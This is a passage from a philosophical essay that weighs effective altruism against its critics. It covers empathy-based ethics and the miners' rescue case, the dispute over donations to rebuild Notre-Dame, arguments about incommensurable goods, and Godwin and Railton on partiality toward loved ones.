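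The American philosopher Michael Slote disagrees. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007), he argues that an act is wrong if and only if it shows a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. Even people with fully developed empathy feel more for those they can see, for family and friends, and for those in danger now. The people choosing in the miners' case may have only read about the cave-in and may never meet anyone from either group, so distance doesn't explain why most of them would want to attempt the rescue. Slote's explanation is that the ten are already in danger. He says someone who buys the devices instead isn't compassionate, even if they do it to save more lives. This is partly a claim about how people judge one another's characters, which psychologists have since tested in experiments.

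But Slote doesn't think that present danger outweighs any number of later deaths. In a note he accepts that letting trapped miners die in order to save ten times as many need not show a lack of compassion. Let one miner trapped now count for as much as *w* miners later. Then the rescue should go ahead if

10 × *w* > the number of later deaths.

For an impartial chooser *w* is 1, so they wouldn't rescue the ten if eleven people would die later as a result. Slote's *w* is higher, but apparently not much above 10. He would presumably rescue the ten even if twenty people would die later as a result, and he wouldn't condemn someone who let the ten die to save a hundred.

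A bed net is a safety device that prevents a future illness in a child nobody can name. Suppose a donor about to buy nets reads in the local paper about a girl who will die without an $11,000 operation. The same money spent on nets would save two lives, few enough that on Slote's view the donor should probably pay for the operation. If the operation cost $110,000, the nets would save twenty, and his view would no longer clearly favour the girl. This preference for an identified person matters more in practice than a moderate preference for compatriots, which is usually too weak to change the choice between nets and a safety programme at home. An appeal for a named child could easily involve a sum small enough for Slote's view to favour the child.

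Cottingham (2010), in *Empathy and Ethics*, complains that once the numbers are large enough to settle the matter, Slote is counting lives and calling it empathy. Slote (2010), in *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier*, answers that most philosophers who think it wrong to kill one person to save five would allow killing one to save some much larger number, and that this doesn't make them consequentialists. His answer is fair, but it leaves him closer to the effective altruists than his talk of compassion suggests. Both count people, and they differ over how much extra weight to give those in danger now.

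Cottingham has a second objection, which I think is stronger. Slote may have explained why people feel worse about abandoning the ten, but that doesn't justify the feeling. Slote had also written that the soldiers who shot civilians at My Lai, during the Vietnam War, did something worse than airmen who killed civilians they never saw. Cottingham replied that modern weapons have given people good reason to distrust that reaction. Slote now says he doesn't know what to think about the killing cases.

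### Choosing without knowing who one is

In *Overriding Virtue*, the utilitarian Richard Yetter Chappell (2019) argues directly against Slote. He thinks that when people are simply helping strangers, they should help as many as they can, as much as they can, wherever those strangers are. He limits this claim to beneficence, so people may still have duties to their own children, and there may be things they must never do to anyone, however much good would come of it.

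Chappell begins with the objection that if people turned out to naturally feel more empathy for members of their own race, that wouldn't make racial favouritism right. Slote had seen this problem. He found little evidence that such a bias is innate, but admitted that his theory might be "hostage to future biological and psychological research". Chappell thinks the mere possibility is enough to defeat the theory. In a world where people's natural empathy was racially biased, some other theory would have to explain why racism was wrong. That theory could also explain it in our world, so it's unclear why we would need Slote's.

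Slote has since told Chappell that he no longer thinks his theory depends on the evidence in this way. He could say, for instance, that empathy that is weaker for people of a different skin colour isn't fully developed. But then he needs some test of full development besides what people naturally feel, and Chappell can ask whether empathy that is weaker for next year's miners would pass it.

Chappell's next argument uses the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls made famous. In this version, you choose a policy for the mine purely out of self-interest, knowing that you will be one of the thirty miners but not which one. You have a 10 in 30 chance of living if the policy is to rescue, and a 20 in 30 chance if it is to buy the devices. Anyone sensible would choose the devices, and would still narrowly prefer them if they saved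 eleven. Chappell concludes that the rescuers have let their feelings matter more than other people's lives, which he calls "self-indulgent".

The veil argument answers Buchak's Christians better than it may seem to. They fear that counting lives means losing sight of individuals, but each miner behind the veil thinks only about their own life rather than adding people up. The larger number matters to them only because it improves their chances. A critic who thinks that counting lives disrespects individuals has to explain why every miner would choose it.

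The critic can reply that the veil hides what love responds to. Once the roof has fallen, the rescuers know which ten miners are underground, and their families may be waiting at the top of the shaft. Choosing as if nobody knew this ignores something true, though it is harder to say whether it ought to count. A miners' union could vote on the policy when no one was trapped, and its members would have the same reason as people behind the veil to prefer the devices. If they did vote that way, the ten men underground would have agreed to the policy in advance, but many people would still find it very hard to hold them to it.

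### Two banknotes and two lives

Chappell accepts that something looks wrong with a person who can leave the ten to die without an inner struggle. His account of what a good person would feel starts with Bertrand Russell's description of how sympathy grows. A small child cries because a brother is crying. Later the child may come to feel for people it has no special affection for, and for suffering it can't see. A few people can even be moved by statistics, an ability Russell thought both important and rare. Chappell's ideally good person would have this ability in full, so she would feel the needs of distant people as strongly as those of the people in front of her, and no one would call her callous for saving the greater number.

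Most people aren't like her. For them Chappell proposes a virtue he calls abstract benevolence, the disposition to let general moral reasons override or redirect the urge to help whoever's need is most vivid when other people's need is greater. Sullivan may be closer to this than she sounds. She believes people can love strangers who don't exist yet, as expectant parents do. If so, a loving person can care about the miners who will die ten years from now, and the Love Ethic doesn't obviously favour the rescue.

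Chappell cares whether abstract benevolence overrides sympathy or redirects it. For example, a woman might walk past a homeless shelter on her way to donate to a charity abroad that will do more good. If she redirects her sympathy, all of it goes to the people abroad, and she feels nothing for the people in the shelter. If she overrides it, she still feels drawn to help them but keeps walking. Redirecting would be more comfortable, but Chappell doesn't think that makes it a virtue. He thinks a virtuous person's feelings should fit the facts, including the fact that the people in the shelter still need help.

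He explains this with money. It would be bizarre to feel torn between two £20 notes, because each is only a means to the same things. Choosing which of two drowning people to save is different, even if the reasons on each side are equal, because the survivor doesn't make up for the one who died. Chappell concludes that a good person wants each of them to live, separately, and so should feel ambivalent rather than indifferent. The same holds when the numbers are unequal. An investor who moves her savings to a better fund has no reason to miss the old one, but someone who saves three people and not a fourth should still regret the fourth person's death. The fourth person's interest was outweighed but not cancelled, and the regret it still warrants is the moral remainder.

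A person can prefer to save more people without thinking of them as interchangeable. Someone who cares about each of the thirty miners has ten separate reasons to attempt the rescue and twenty to buy the devices.

A more radical critic will deny that the twenty reasons combine. The American philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that nobody is required to save the greater number, and said that he would flip a coin to decide which group to save. None of the twenty miners will suffer twenty deaths, and each stands to lose the same as each of the ten. Some philosophers add that if a rescuer saves one stranger and lets three others drown, the rescuer wrongs none of the three, because none had a better claim to be saved than the one who was.

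There is a good reply to this that doesn't appeal to totals either. Suppose a rescuer can save either of two people but not both, so a coin flip is fair. Now add a third person who could be saved along with one of them. If the rescuer still flips a coin, the third person's life has made no difference to what the rescuer does, and that person can fairly complain. Slote doesn't need Taurek's view, because he lets numbers count. But a critic who objects to any adding up of people seems to need something like it, and so has to accept the coin flip even when one side has more people.

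### Whether feeling torn is enough

Chappell tests his view on Mrs Jellyby, who in Dickens's *Bleak House* devotes herself to good works in Africa while neglecting her own children. She would still be in the wrong even if she felt terrible about it. Chappell thinks this is because she owes her children care, so she fails as a parent and not as a philanthropist. The woman passing the shelter has no such obligation to the people inside. If she does owe something to her neighbours or fellow citizens, which Chappell doubts, she must meet that obligation too before she turns to beneficence. Once she has met all her obligations, it's enough that she feels drawn to help the people she passes.

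It probably wouldn't be enough for Sullivan, because the moral remainder concerns the people a donor doesn't help, and Sullivan also worries about how donors see the people they do help. The woman may feel bad about the shelter and know nothing about the families who will sleep under her nets. She could learn about them, and she might be a better person for it, but she would have no reason to buy fewer nets, so Sullivan's complaint is more relevant to how donors give than to where.

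Regret is also an unreliable guide to what the donor has passed over. As Chappell notes, people can't regret everything regrettable, and what they feel depends heavily on what they happen to notice. The woman will feel worse about the shelter than about an equally good charity in Peru whose leaflet she threw away.

Feeling torn seems least adequate when the person in need is a few feet away. *The callousness objection* (Mogensen, 2019), a chapter in the same volume as Chappell's, returns to Singer's pond. Some philosophers hold that the duty to save distant strangers by donating is as strong as the duty to save the drowning child. If so, it seems that if the walker could save two lives by selling his expensive clothes, he ought to keep them dry and let the child drown, which hardly anyone can believe.

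In practice the conflict would be rare. At GiveWell's current estimates, saving a life costs about eighteen times as much as a $300 suit, so the walker should ruin the suit. The money could save two lives instead only if he were wearing something worth $11,000, such as an expensive watch he had no time to take off.

Effective altruists could say that their project covers only the resources people set aside for doing good, and does not require anyone to let a child drown. But many members think they have a duty to give. Amy Berg's review of the volume, *Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer, Effective Altruism*, cites a 2017 survey in which 56.5 per cent of respondents saw effective altruism as a duty or obligation. Berg thinks Mogensen's problem applies to the movement only if it makes moral claims of this kind.

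Mogensen wants to hold both that the duty to donate is as strong as the duty at the pond and that the walker must save the child. Mogensen's talk on the same problem, *Should you let one drown to save a greater number through donations?*, considers three responses. Two of the three are to accept the conclusion and let the child drown, or to judge acts separately from character, so that leaving the child might be the right act even though only a horrible person could do it. The second resembles Chappell's approach, though it asks the walker to do what no decent person could bring themselves to do.

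The remaining response depends on the difference between identified and statistical lives. The child in the pond will certainly die without help. The $11,000 would buy about 1,800 nets, each with roughly a one in nine hundred chance of saving someone. If we compare the claims one at a time, no family waiting for a net has nearly as much at stake as the child does. This comparison considers people individually, as the critics demand, and it explains why the walker should wade in.

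It also means that two children will die for lack of those nets, and each will lose as much as the child in the pond would have. Suppose someone had written their names and sealed them in an envelope. It is hard to see why opening it should change the walker's duty. And if the difference between identified and statistical lives does justify ruining the watch, it should also justify paying for the girl's operation instead of the nets, a choice that effective altruists advise donors not to make.

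## Beauty, heritage and inspiration as goods that should not be priced

The fire that destroyed the roof and spire of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris on 15 April 2019 killed nobody. The people who paid to rebuild it weren't saving their own children or answering an appeal for a named victim, so arguments from love and compassion do little to justify their gifts. Defenders of these gifts usually argue instead that nobody can measure a cathedral against lives, or that nobody should try.

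### The dispute over the cathedral

Pledges passed €1 billion little more than a day after the Notre-Dame fire, though France's union of construction economists expected the rebuilding to cost between €300 million and €600 million. The yellow-vest protesters, who had been demonstrating for months about the cost of living, asked about the poor. Singer and Plant (2019) put the protesters' question bluntly in *How many lives is Notre Dame worth?* They expected many readers to say that the cathedral and human lives couldn't be compared, and replied that nobody could then know what was best to do. They offered their own answer as a starting point for a better one. According to an essay in Seen & Unseen, a Christian online magazine, they estimated that €1 billion spent on things like bed nets could prevent about 285,000 early deaths.

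Amy Schiller, who had worked as a fundraising consultant, thought Singer was asking the wrong question and wanted to know how anyone could put a number on a holy space. In her book *The Price of Humanity* (2023), she argues that governments should keep people alive and that philanthropists should pay for what makes life feel meaningful, such as libraries, parks and places of worship. She calls this magnificence, the usual English name for Aristotle's virtue of spending well on great public things. In December 2024, the month the cathedral reopened, Emma Goldberg of the New York Times drew heavily on Schiller in an article about whether donors should optimise charity at all. When Goldberg discussed the article with KERA (2025), a public radio station in Dallas, one theme was how strictly pursuing efficiency can harm small local organisations.

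Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who supports effective altruism, answered that the $760 million spent on the cathedral could have saved 47,500 people from malaria. He imagined walking through his home town in New Hampshire, which has about a fifth that many people, telling everyone he met, "I think you need to die to make a cathedral pretty", and then doing the same in one town after another. A hostile essayist later quoted the passage in City Journal.

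Maria Baer replied in *Thou shalt make beauty for beauty's sake*, an opinion piece for the evangelical magazine WORLD. She recalls the Gospel story of a woman who pours costly perfume on Jesus. When his disciples complain that she could have sold it and given the money to the poor, he tells them that she has done a beautiful thing. Baer thinks beauty is morally good because God loves it. She says most prominent effective altruists are materialists, who cannot explain why a life is worth more than a marble column. But materialists can explain this by pointing out that people can suffer, unlike columns. Baer is more careful about charity than her title suggests, since she doesn't think giving to a restoration is morally equal to feeding a homeless person on the pavement in front of you.

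The City Journal essayist thought that art helps make life worth living and that "bare existence is not enough". Matthews had said that David Geffen's $100 million gift to renovate a New York concert hall disgusted him. The essayist had heard Handel's *Messiah* in that hall the night before reading Matthews.

Julia Wise, a long-standing member of the effective altruism movement, found something ugly both in funding culture while people die of poverty and in caring only about redistribution. She imagined a mother whose toddler is dying because of contaminated water. A philanthropist of Schiller's kind would have to tell her that he was sorry her government was too poor to help, but that his support for an art museum affirmed the value of humanity in general. She also pointed out that money given close to home stays where the rich live. New York City has 119 billionaires, while most African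 countries have none. But Wise loves great buildings, and she admitted that in a fully equal Florence, Michelangelo would have worked on a farm. If donors cared only about redistribution, she thought, they might end up with a huge population whose lives were barely worth living. She wanted more of the money for culture to go to things that many people can enjoy, and she didn't mind people paying for opera as long as nobody called it superior to saving lives.

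### What the money would have bought

The opportunity cost of the restoration depends on what it cost and on the price of saving a life. *Le chantier de la cathédrale de Notre-Dame* (2025), a report by France's national auditors, the Cour des comptes, gives a budget of €717 million, made up of €165 million for making the ruin safe and €552 million for the work that allowed it to reopen. The total is about $760 million at the December 2024 exchange rate, which matches Matthews's figure. Baer's figure of €790 million is about a tenth higher. Singer and Plant used the sum pledged, which was larger than either.

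| Estimate | Money | Cost per life saved | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and Plant, 2019 | €1 billion ($1.1 billion) | about $3,900 | 285,000 |
| Matthews, 2024 | $760 million | $16,000 | 47,500 |
| GiveWell's current average for nets | $760 million | $5,500 | about 138,000 |

The bottom row is too optimistic, because nets save fewer lives per dollar as spending grows. At $6 each, $760 million would buy about 127 million nets, more than all those that GiveWell's donors paid for between 2009 and 2024. The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys most of these nets, estimates in *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) that it could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years, so the cathedral cost about as much as one year of that programme. Matthews's $16,000 is nearly three times GiveWell's average, which leaves plenty of room for diminishing returns. A fair estimate is between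 47,500 and 138,000 lives.

Baer objects that giving ten dollars to Notre-Dame doesn't take ten dollars from an aid worker in Zambia. This is true, but an opportunity cost doesn't require anyone to lose money they already have. Bernard Arnault, who controls the luxury group LVMH, pledged €200 million to Notre-Dame. At Singer and Plant's exchange rate that is $220 million, which would have saved 40,000 lives at GiveWell's average cost per life saved. Arnault could have spent the money that way, whether or not he considered it.

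In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For December 2024* (2024), Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, argued that gifts to cathedrals and gifts to global health barely displace each other, because different donors care about them. The City Journal essayist likewise thought that the billionaires would not have given the money without the fire. If one dollar in a hundred would otherwise have gone to nets, those nets would have saved about 1,400 lives, not 138,000. This matters to effective altruists deciding whether to campaign against such gifts, but it doesn't help a donor with €200 million decide what to do with it. Alexander thinks effective altruists shouldn't campaign against them, and that people should give a fixed share of their income to effective charities and then spend the rest as they like without criticism.

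The cathedral might also have survived without any donors, because it belongs to the French state, which would probably have paid for the work. In that case the donors' main effect was to save French taxpayers €717 million, and what the gifts achieved depends on what the government did with the savings. The HeraldNet's *Give your money where it can do the most good*, an opinion piece about the Metropolitan Museum's purchase of a small painting by the medieval artist Duccio, makes a similar point. Without the museum's money, the painting would have gone to the next-highest bidder, and the same money would have paid for 100,000 operations to repair childbirth injuries.

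Donors now face the choice again. Gifts to Notre-Dame exceeded the two budgets, and the auditors expected at least €140 million to be left for repairing damage that predated the fire. The body in charge, Rebâtir Notre-Dame de Paris, wants to do more. Its *Projects seeking support* lists work for 2026 to 2031, including the north and south rose windows, and it still needs €130 million for this work. At $1.10 to the euro, that sum would save 26,000 lives at GiveWell's average cost per life saved.

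### Three meanings of "cannot be quantified"

People who say the worth of Notre-Dame can't be quantified may mean that nobody has measured it yet. The Seen & Unseen essay describes how its writer lost a brother and a baby son to violent deaths within eighteen months, came to see other people as a threat, and reconnected with them through beauty. No estimate of the cathedral's benefits includes people in that position, but one could. Economists have methods for estimating what heritage is worth to people, and a careful study might find that the cathedral does far more good than its critics think.

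A second person may mean that the two goods are incommensurable. On this view, even someone who knew exactly what the cathedral does for every visitor, and what each child loses by dying of malaria, would have no common scale for comparing them.

Others who say these goods should not be priced mean that pricing a thing damages or insults it. A man might be able to name a sum he would accept to miss his daughter's wedding, but she would have reason to be hurt if he began working it out.

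Schiller's question about the holy space is mainly about the damage that pricing does, not about how to measure the space's value. Her hope that gifts to common spaces will affirm a value "beyond price" suggests she also thinks there is no common scale for comparing that value with others. Baer's argument that effective altruists overestimate how well anyone can predict causes and effects is about measurement, and it applies to bed nets as well as cathedrals. Baer comes closer to Schiller when she says people who scoff at the price of art end up valuing money too much.

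The City Journal essayist makes all three arguments, and a fourth that doesn't fit with them. The argument that art makes life worth living is about measurement, since a spreadsheet that leaves art out is then missing some of the benefit. The remark that monuments, like people, are not interchangeable is about scales. The complaint that Matthews's reasoning has no end, and would soon have people asking how many deaths their phone is worth, is closer to a complaint about pricing. But the essayist also approves of the mayor of central Paris, who felt that "something bigger than life" was at stake, and of William Faulkner, who said that Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" was worth any number of old ladies. Faulkner was comparing the poem with human lives and ranking the poem higher.

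### A church organ and a clinic

The best-known argument that some goods lack a common scale uses small improvements. Suppose a town receives a legacy that will pay either to restore the organ in its old church or to run a physiotherapy clinic for five years. The mayor knows all the relevant facts and thinks neither is better. They might seem to be equally good. But if two £20 notes lie on a table and someone adds a penny to one of them, that side becomes the better one. So let the organ builder offer to polish the organ case for nothing. The mayor is glad, and still doesn't think that the organ is now the better choice. The argument runs:

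1. The organ is not better than the clinic, and the clinic is not better than the organ.
2. The organ with a polished case is better than the organ without one.
3. The organ with a polished case is not better than the clinic.
4. If the organ and the clinic were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So they are not equally good.

The Israeli legal philosopher Joseph Raz used this pattern to identify incommensurable options in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and a third could be better than one but not the other. Raz thought that in such cases reason doesn't settle what to do, and the person may simply choose.

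One could doubt the first step, since perhaps either the organ or the clinic is better and the mayor can't tell which. Polishing the organ's case would then not settle the choice, because a tiny improvement rarely resolves a large uncertainty. On this view, the problem is one of imperfect measurement after all. The English philosopher John Broome replies instead that "better than" is vague, like "bald". There may be no fact about exactly when an improved organ becomes better than the clinic, just as there is no fact about which lost hair makes a man bald.

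Ruth Chang, an American philosopher, accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it makes the goods incomparable. She separates two ideas that people often confuse. Goods are incommensurable if no unit measures them both, and incomparable if nothing can be said about how they stand to each other. Her example is creativity, which has no unit, though Mozart was plainly more creative than a talentless painter. She imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the one before, from the talentless one to Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that Mozart can be compared with one painter in the series but not with the next, who is almost the same. So he must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Neither was more creative, and the small-improvement argument suggests that they weren't exactly equal. She concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and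 equal, which she calls being "on a par".

Chang's reasoning also applies to the cathedral. If spending the money on nets would save no lives and prevent only one mild fever, restoring Notre-Dame would be better. If the nets would save ten million lives, hardly anyone would rebuild the spire. In between, there may be a range in which neither choice is better. Within that range, saving one more life wouldn't settle the matter, though that life would still count.

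A defender of the donors therefore has to show at least that 47,500 falls below *n*₂. Saying that the goods are incommensurable isn't enough, because someone who thinks that *n*₂ is about ten can agree with everything Raz and Chang say and still think the restoration a terrible use of the money. Anyone who says instead that a cathedral and lives are completely incomparable must deny that ten million deaths would settle the question.

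### When asking the price is the offence

Raz also pointed out that many people would be indignant if someone offered them money to spend a month away from their husband or wife, yet some of them take well-paid jobs that keep them away for longer. He thought they were being consistent. Believing that companionship isn't for sale is part of being a companion, so anyone willing to put a price on the month would be less capable of the relationship. People refuse the offer because of this belief, not because they think the month is worth a very large sum.

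In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson extends this idea beyond relationships. She thinks goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. Some goods are things to use, and a person who sells one for a good price has no reason for regret. Others should be respected, loved, admired or held in awe. People express these attitudes through their actions, so an action can be wrong because it treats a good in the wrong way, even if it produces more of that good. On this view, a donor who asks how many children's lives Notre-Dame is worth is already treating the cathedral, and perhaps the children too, as something to use.

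This explains why Singer's question bothered Schiller even though Singer might have been ready to hear that the cathedral was worth a great many lives. But people have often made calculations about holy things without making them less holy. The French restoration budget included €66.5 million for price rises and €38.63 million for unforeseen problems, and the project's managers worked out whether finishing late would cost more than taking special steps to finish by 2024. Schiller could reply that they were pricing the repairs, not the cathedral. That reply works less well for Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan who broke up sacred vessels to ransom prisoners of war. He argued that the Church had gold in order to spend it on people in need. Ambrose compared holy objects with lives, and few people would say that he failed to understand what was holy about the objects.

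In 2000 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues published several studies of the offence caused by what they called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs a sacred value such as life against a secular one such as money. In one study, participants read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In the taboo version, Robert can pay for a liver transplant that will save Johnny, aged five, or keep the $1 million for equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose which of two dying boys receives it. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose and whether he decided quickly and easily or after long thought.

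When the choice was between two boys, participants thought better of Robert if he had agonised over it, whichever boy he saved. When the choice was between Johnny and the money, they judged him more harshly if he had lingered, even if he saved Johnny. They also tended to want to make up for what they had read, for example by being more willing to help a campaign for organ donation. Another study in the series asked about buying and selling things like votes, body parts and the right to adopt orphans. Most people were outraged, but libertarians were much less so.

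These cases were hypothetical, and people's anger at a comparison doesn't show that it is wrong. A hospital that never weighs $1 million of equipment against one transplant may let other patients die. In later work, Tetlock found that much of the outrage fades once someone explains that the money saved on one life will go to save others, because the trade-off then looks tragic rather than taboo.

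The experiments help explain why the argument over Notre-Dame became so bitter. Each side thought the other had put a price on something sacred. Matthews described a tragic trade-off between saving lives and restoring the cathedral, but he also described the restoration as making a cathedral "pretty", which treats it as a secular good. To readers who hold the cathedral sacred, he had put a price on it by comparing cost-effectiveness. Matthews was outraged because he thought the donors had done what Robert does when he keeps the $1 million.

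### Whether every budget is a ranking

Effective altruists reply that people who refuse to compare such goods with lives still rank them, but don't state the ranking. In a comment on Wisdom of Crowds, a newsletter on politics and religion, a reader supposed that $750 million would save 10,000 poor children. The reader argued that anyone with an opinion on how to spend the money, whether Catholic or utilitarian, has already put a value on the cathedral. On this view, the cathedral's supporters think it is worth more than 10,000 lives but don't like hearing it.

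The reply is right that the money has to go somewhere, and that giving it to the cathedral has the same results whether or not the donor has thought about nets. But that doesn't show that the donor has compared the two. People can choose an option without judging it better, for example by tossing a coin or keeping a promise. The managers of the Notre-Dame restoration needed large donors' consent to spend leftover money on older damage, and they reserved small donors' gifts for repairs that the fire had made necessary. They could not have spent any of the money on nets, however highly they valued children's lives. Since they chose stonework because of these obligations, we can't infer from that choice how many lives they think a rose window is worth.

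A free choice does not always reveal a numerical value either. If the mayor picks the organ, an economist may infer that she values it at least as much as the clinic. But if the two were on a par, she could just as reasonably have picked the clinic, and the economist would have inferred that she values the clinic at least as much as the organ.

A better argument for making comparisons explicit is that people who don't make them can end up with less of one good and no more of the other. Suppose a foundation restores a chapel for $1 million in its first year. In its second year it turns down an equally fine chapel that would cost $500,000 to restore, and gives that $500,000 to a health programme that saves a life for every $10,000. It has restored one chapel and saved 50 people. If it had restored the cheaper chapel and given the other $1 million to the health programme, it would have restored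 one equally fine chapel and saved 100 people, but the trustees never considered the two decisions together.

But the trustees could have avoided this just by comparing one chapel with the other, without deciding how many lives a chapel is worth. Much of what effective altruists want from cost-effectiveness analysis is this kind of comparison between similar goods, and critics who think lives and beauty are incommensurable have no reason to oppose it.

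A different danger arises when goods are on a par. Suppose the town has the organ with the polished case. The mayor may give it up for the clinic, since neither is better. The next year her successor may give up the clinic for the organ without the polished case, for the same reason. Each exchange was reasonable, but the town is now worse off than when it started. People who refuse to price things therefore need some other discipline to avoid such losses. The officials can do this by sticking to an earlier choice, so the mayor's decision for the clinic gives her successor a new reason to keep it.

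The point about budgets is a bigger problem for Schiller than for Raz. Raz can say that a donor may choose either the cathedral or the nets if neither is better. Schiller thinks philanthropists should stop trying to save lives and pay for magnificence instead, so she needs a reason for favouring one over the other. Her reason is a division of labour in which governments attend to survival. It would be a good reason if governments did so, but the City Journal essayist notes that the Trump administration has dismantled USAID, the agency that ran American foreign aid, and approves of the thinking behind that decision. If rich governments withdraw and philanthropists turn to libraries and concert halls, no one will be responsible for providing nets to the children who need them.

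People who gave to Notre-Dame don't have to accept Schiller's general theory. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University in Indiana, suggests that they wanted to go on having meaningful experiences at the cathedral, and wanted future generations they care about to have them too. Those are good reasons to pay for a building one uses or loves. The donors can admit that they didn't compare the cathedral with other causes, but they then have to argue that people may spend some of their money on what matters to them. That argument gives them no grounds for telling anyone else that cathedrals shouldn't compete with bed nets for donations.

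### Greatness above welfare

Faulkner avoids all these difficulties in his remark about the old ladies, because he compares the two goods and ranks art higher. Friedrich Nietzsche is the usual source for this view. In an 1874 essay on Schopenhauer, he wrote that humanity's only task is to keep producing great individuals. A Nietzschean could say that cathedrals, symphonies and geniuses are what justify a civilisation, and that a comfortable world without them would be a failure however many people lived in it. On this view, effective altruists measure welfare quite accurately, but welfare doesn't matter very much.

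Richard Yetter Chappell, the utilitarian who argued against Slote's preference for the trapped miners, has discussed this in his newsletter as the Nietzschean challenge to effective altruism. He doesn't accept it, but he finds it more interesting than most philosophers' objections to the movement. It challenges the movement's welfarism but not the idea that people should use evidence to do as much good as they can. MacAskill calls welfarism only a working assumption, so a Nietzschean could in principle join the movement and try to get the most greatness per dollar.

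A Nietzschean might not have given to Notre-Dame, because preserving a great building is different from producing new greatness. Nietzsche warned in an essay on history against an antiquarian spirit that preserves the past but can no longer create anything. The money might do more if it went to finding gifted children in places where nobody looks for them, some of whom need bed nets against malaria. The 47,500 people in Matthews's estimate are not far short of the population of Florence when Michelangelo was young, which was perhaps 60,000. Having that many people isn't enough to produce what Florence did, as Wise's remark about Michelangelo on the farm implies, and a Nietzschean may answer that workshops, patrons and rivalry mattered more. But the Nietzschean would then need evidence about which spending produces great work.

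The strictest version of the view holds that any amount of greatness outranks any amount of welfare. This is very hard to believe, because it implies that a city should let a million people die of thirst if the water would let a sculptor finish one slightly better statue. The view also ignores risk. Almost any spending on health has some small chance of saving a future Mozart, so if greatness always comes first, the Nietzschean has to compare tiny chances of genius and can never be sure that funding the concert hall is better.

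On a more moderate view, great works are worth a lot, perhaps many lives, but not an unlimited number. This is much more plausible, but its defenders must answer the question that Singer and Plant asked. Someone who thinks that Notre-Dame was worth 47,500 lives but not a million has set a limit on its value, and can then ask what the cathedral achieves that a cheaper restoration, or a different building, would not.

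## Impartial grounds for living a partial life

People who count everyone's well-being equally can answer the objection from love without giving up that view. Children do badly when nobody in particular loves them, and adults without friends may do little good for strangers. So a person who cared equally about everybody's well-being would probably want most people to keep loving their own families best. A critic can accept all of this and still object that it defends love by its results. The defence also justifies only as much partiality as does good overall, which may be much less than most parents practise.

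### The archbishop and his chambermaid

The English radical William Godwin at first rejected most of this defence but later came round to it. In his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he imagined a fire in the palace of François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, just as Fénelon was planning *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of error and vice. A rescuer can save either Fénelon or his chambermaid. Godwin chose Fénelon, even if the chambermaid was the rescuer's own mother. The mother became a father in later editions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), and the servant is a valet in *Principals of Society*, the second book of the later text. There Godwin asked "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could justify overruling an impartial judgement, and added that the valet ought to have chosen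 to die.

Godwin preferred Archbishop Fénelon to his chambermaid partly because of the good Fénelon's book would do and partly because he thought Fénelon the worthier being. Lamb, in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality*, argues that only the first reason is clearly utilitarian. Effective altruists don't need the second, and it fits badly with giving equal weight to equal interests. They could replace Fénelon with a chemist who is about to finish a malaria vaccine, and say that her life and the chambermaid's matter equally but that many other people's lives depend on hers.

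Godwin also argued that a son who prefers his mother out of gratitude must be mistaken. He thought two people couldn't both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because one benefactor can't be both better and worse than the other. The argument works only if preferring someone means judging them to be better. A son can pull his mother out of the fire without thinking she is a better person than the archbishop.

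Even so, Godwin allowed that in ordinary cases people might provide for their families before strangers, because society looked after the needy so haphazardly that each person needed someone to turn to. He wanted readers to admit this argument "with great caution", especially where money was concerned. By 1800 he listed "the unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the three main errors of his book and credited David Hume with correcting it. By then he had also married the writer Mary Wollstonecraft, who died after giving birth to their daughter. His 1801 reply to the clergyman Samuel Parr, which Lamb quotes, praised family affection for forming a virtuous character and for directing help to people close enough to benefit from it. Godwin still held that such love needs "rigorous limits", and he never changed his mind about the fire.

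Two centuries later, Singer, Cannold and Kuhse (1995) defended Godwin in *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics* and concluded that the modern debate had added little to the old one. That is a little unfair to the modern philosophers. Godwin's concessions contain most of the reasons an impartial person might favour family, but he gave each only a sentence or two, and later writers worked out how much partiality each one justifies.

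### An extra trip to see Linda

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, compares two devoted husbands to explain how someone with an impartial standard could love as the wife in Williams's example hoped her husband did. When a friend admires John's care for his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help when they are especially well placed to, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. Anne might reasonably be hurt to hear it. Juan, given the same compliment, says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that after all they have been through it is almost a part of him to do things for her. He mentions the wider world only when the friend presses him about needier people, saying that it is better when people can have marriages like theirs, and that those who try to save it alone tend to burn out.

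Railton thinks Juan takes morality as seriously as John does, but John seems to make a moral calculation before every kindness, using the consequentialist standard of rightness as a decision procedure too. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" accepts the standard but adopts whatever habits of thought best meet it. Juan acts for Linda's sake, but he also satisfies what Railton calls a counterfactual condition, meaning that he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life morally indefensible.

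Railton's example of a tennis player suggests that someone can hold both attitudes. The player's obsession with winning spoils his game, so a coach tells him to devote himself to the play itself. He comes to love it and wins more, though he would have dropped the new approach if it hadn't worked. He isn't deceiving himself about either the love or the wish to win. *Partisk vs. opartisk moral* (Samuelsson 2015) describes a similar arrangement in discussing a paper by Kuhse, Singer and Maurice Rickard. Following R. M. Hare, Kuhse, Singer and Rickard separate everyday moral thinking, which may be partial, from critical thinking, which must be impartial and has to justify the everyday kind.

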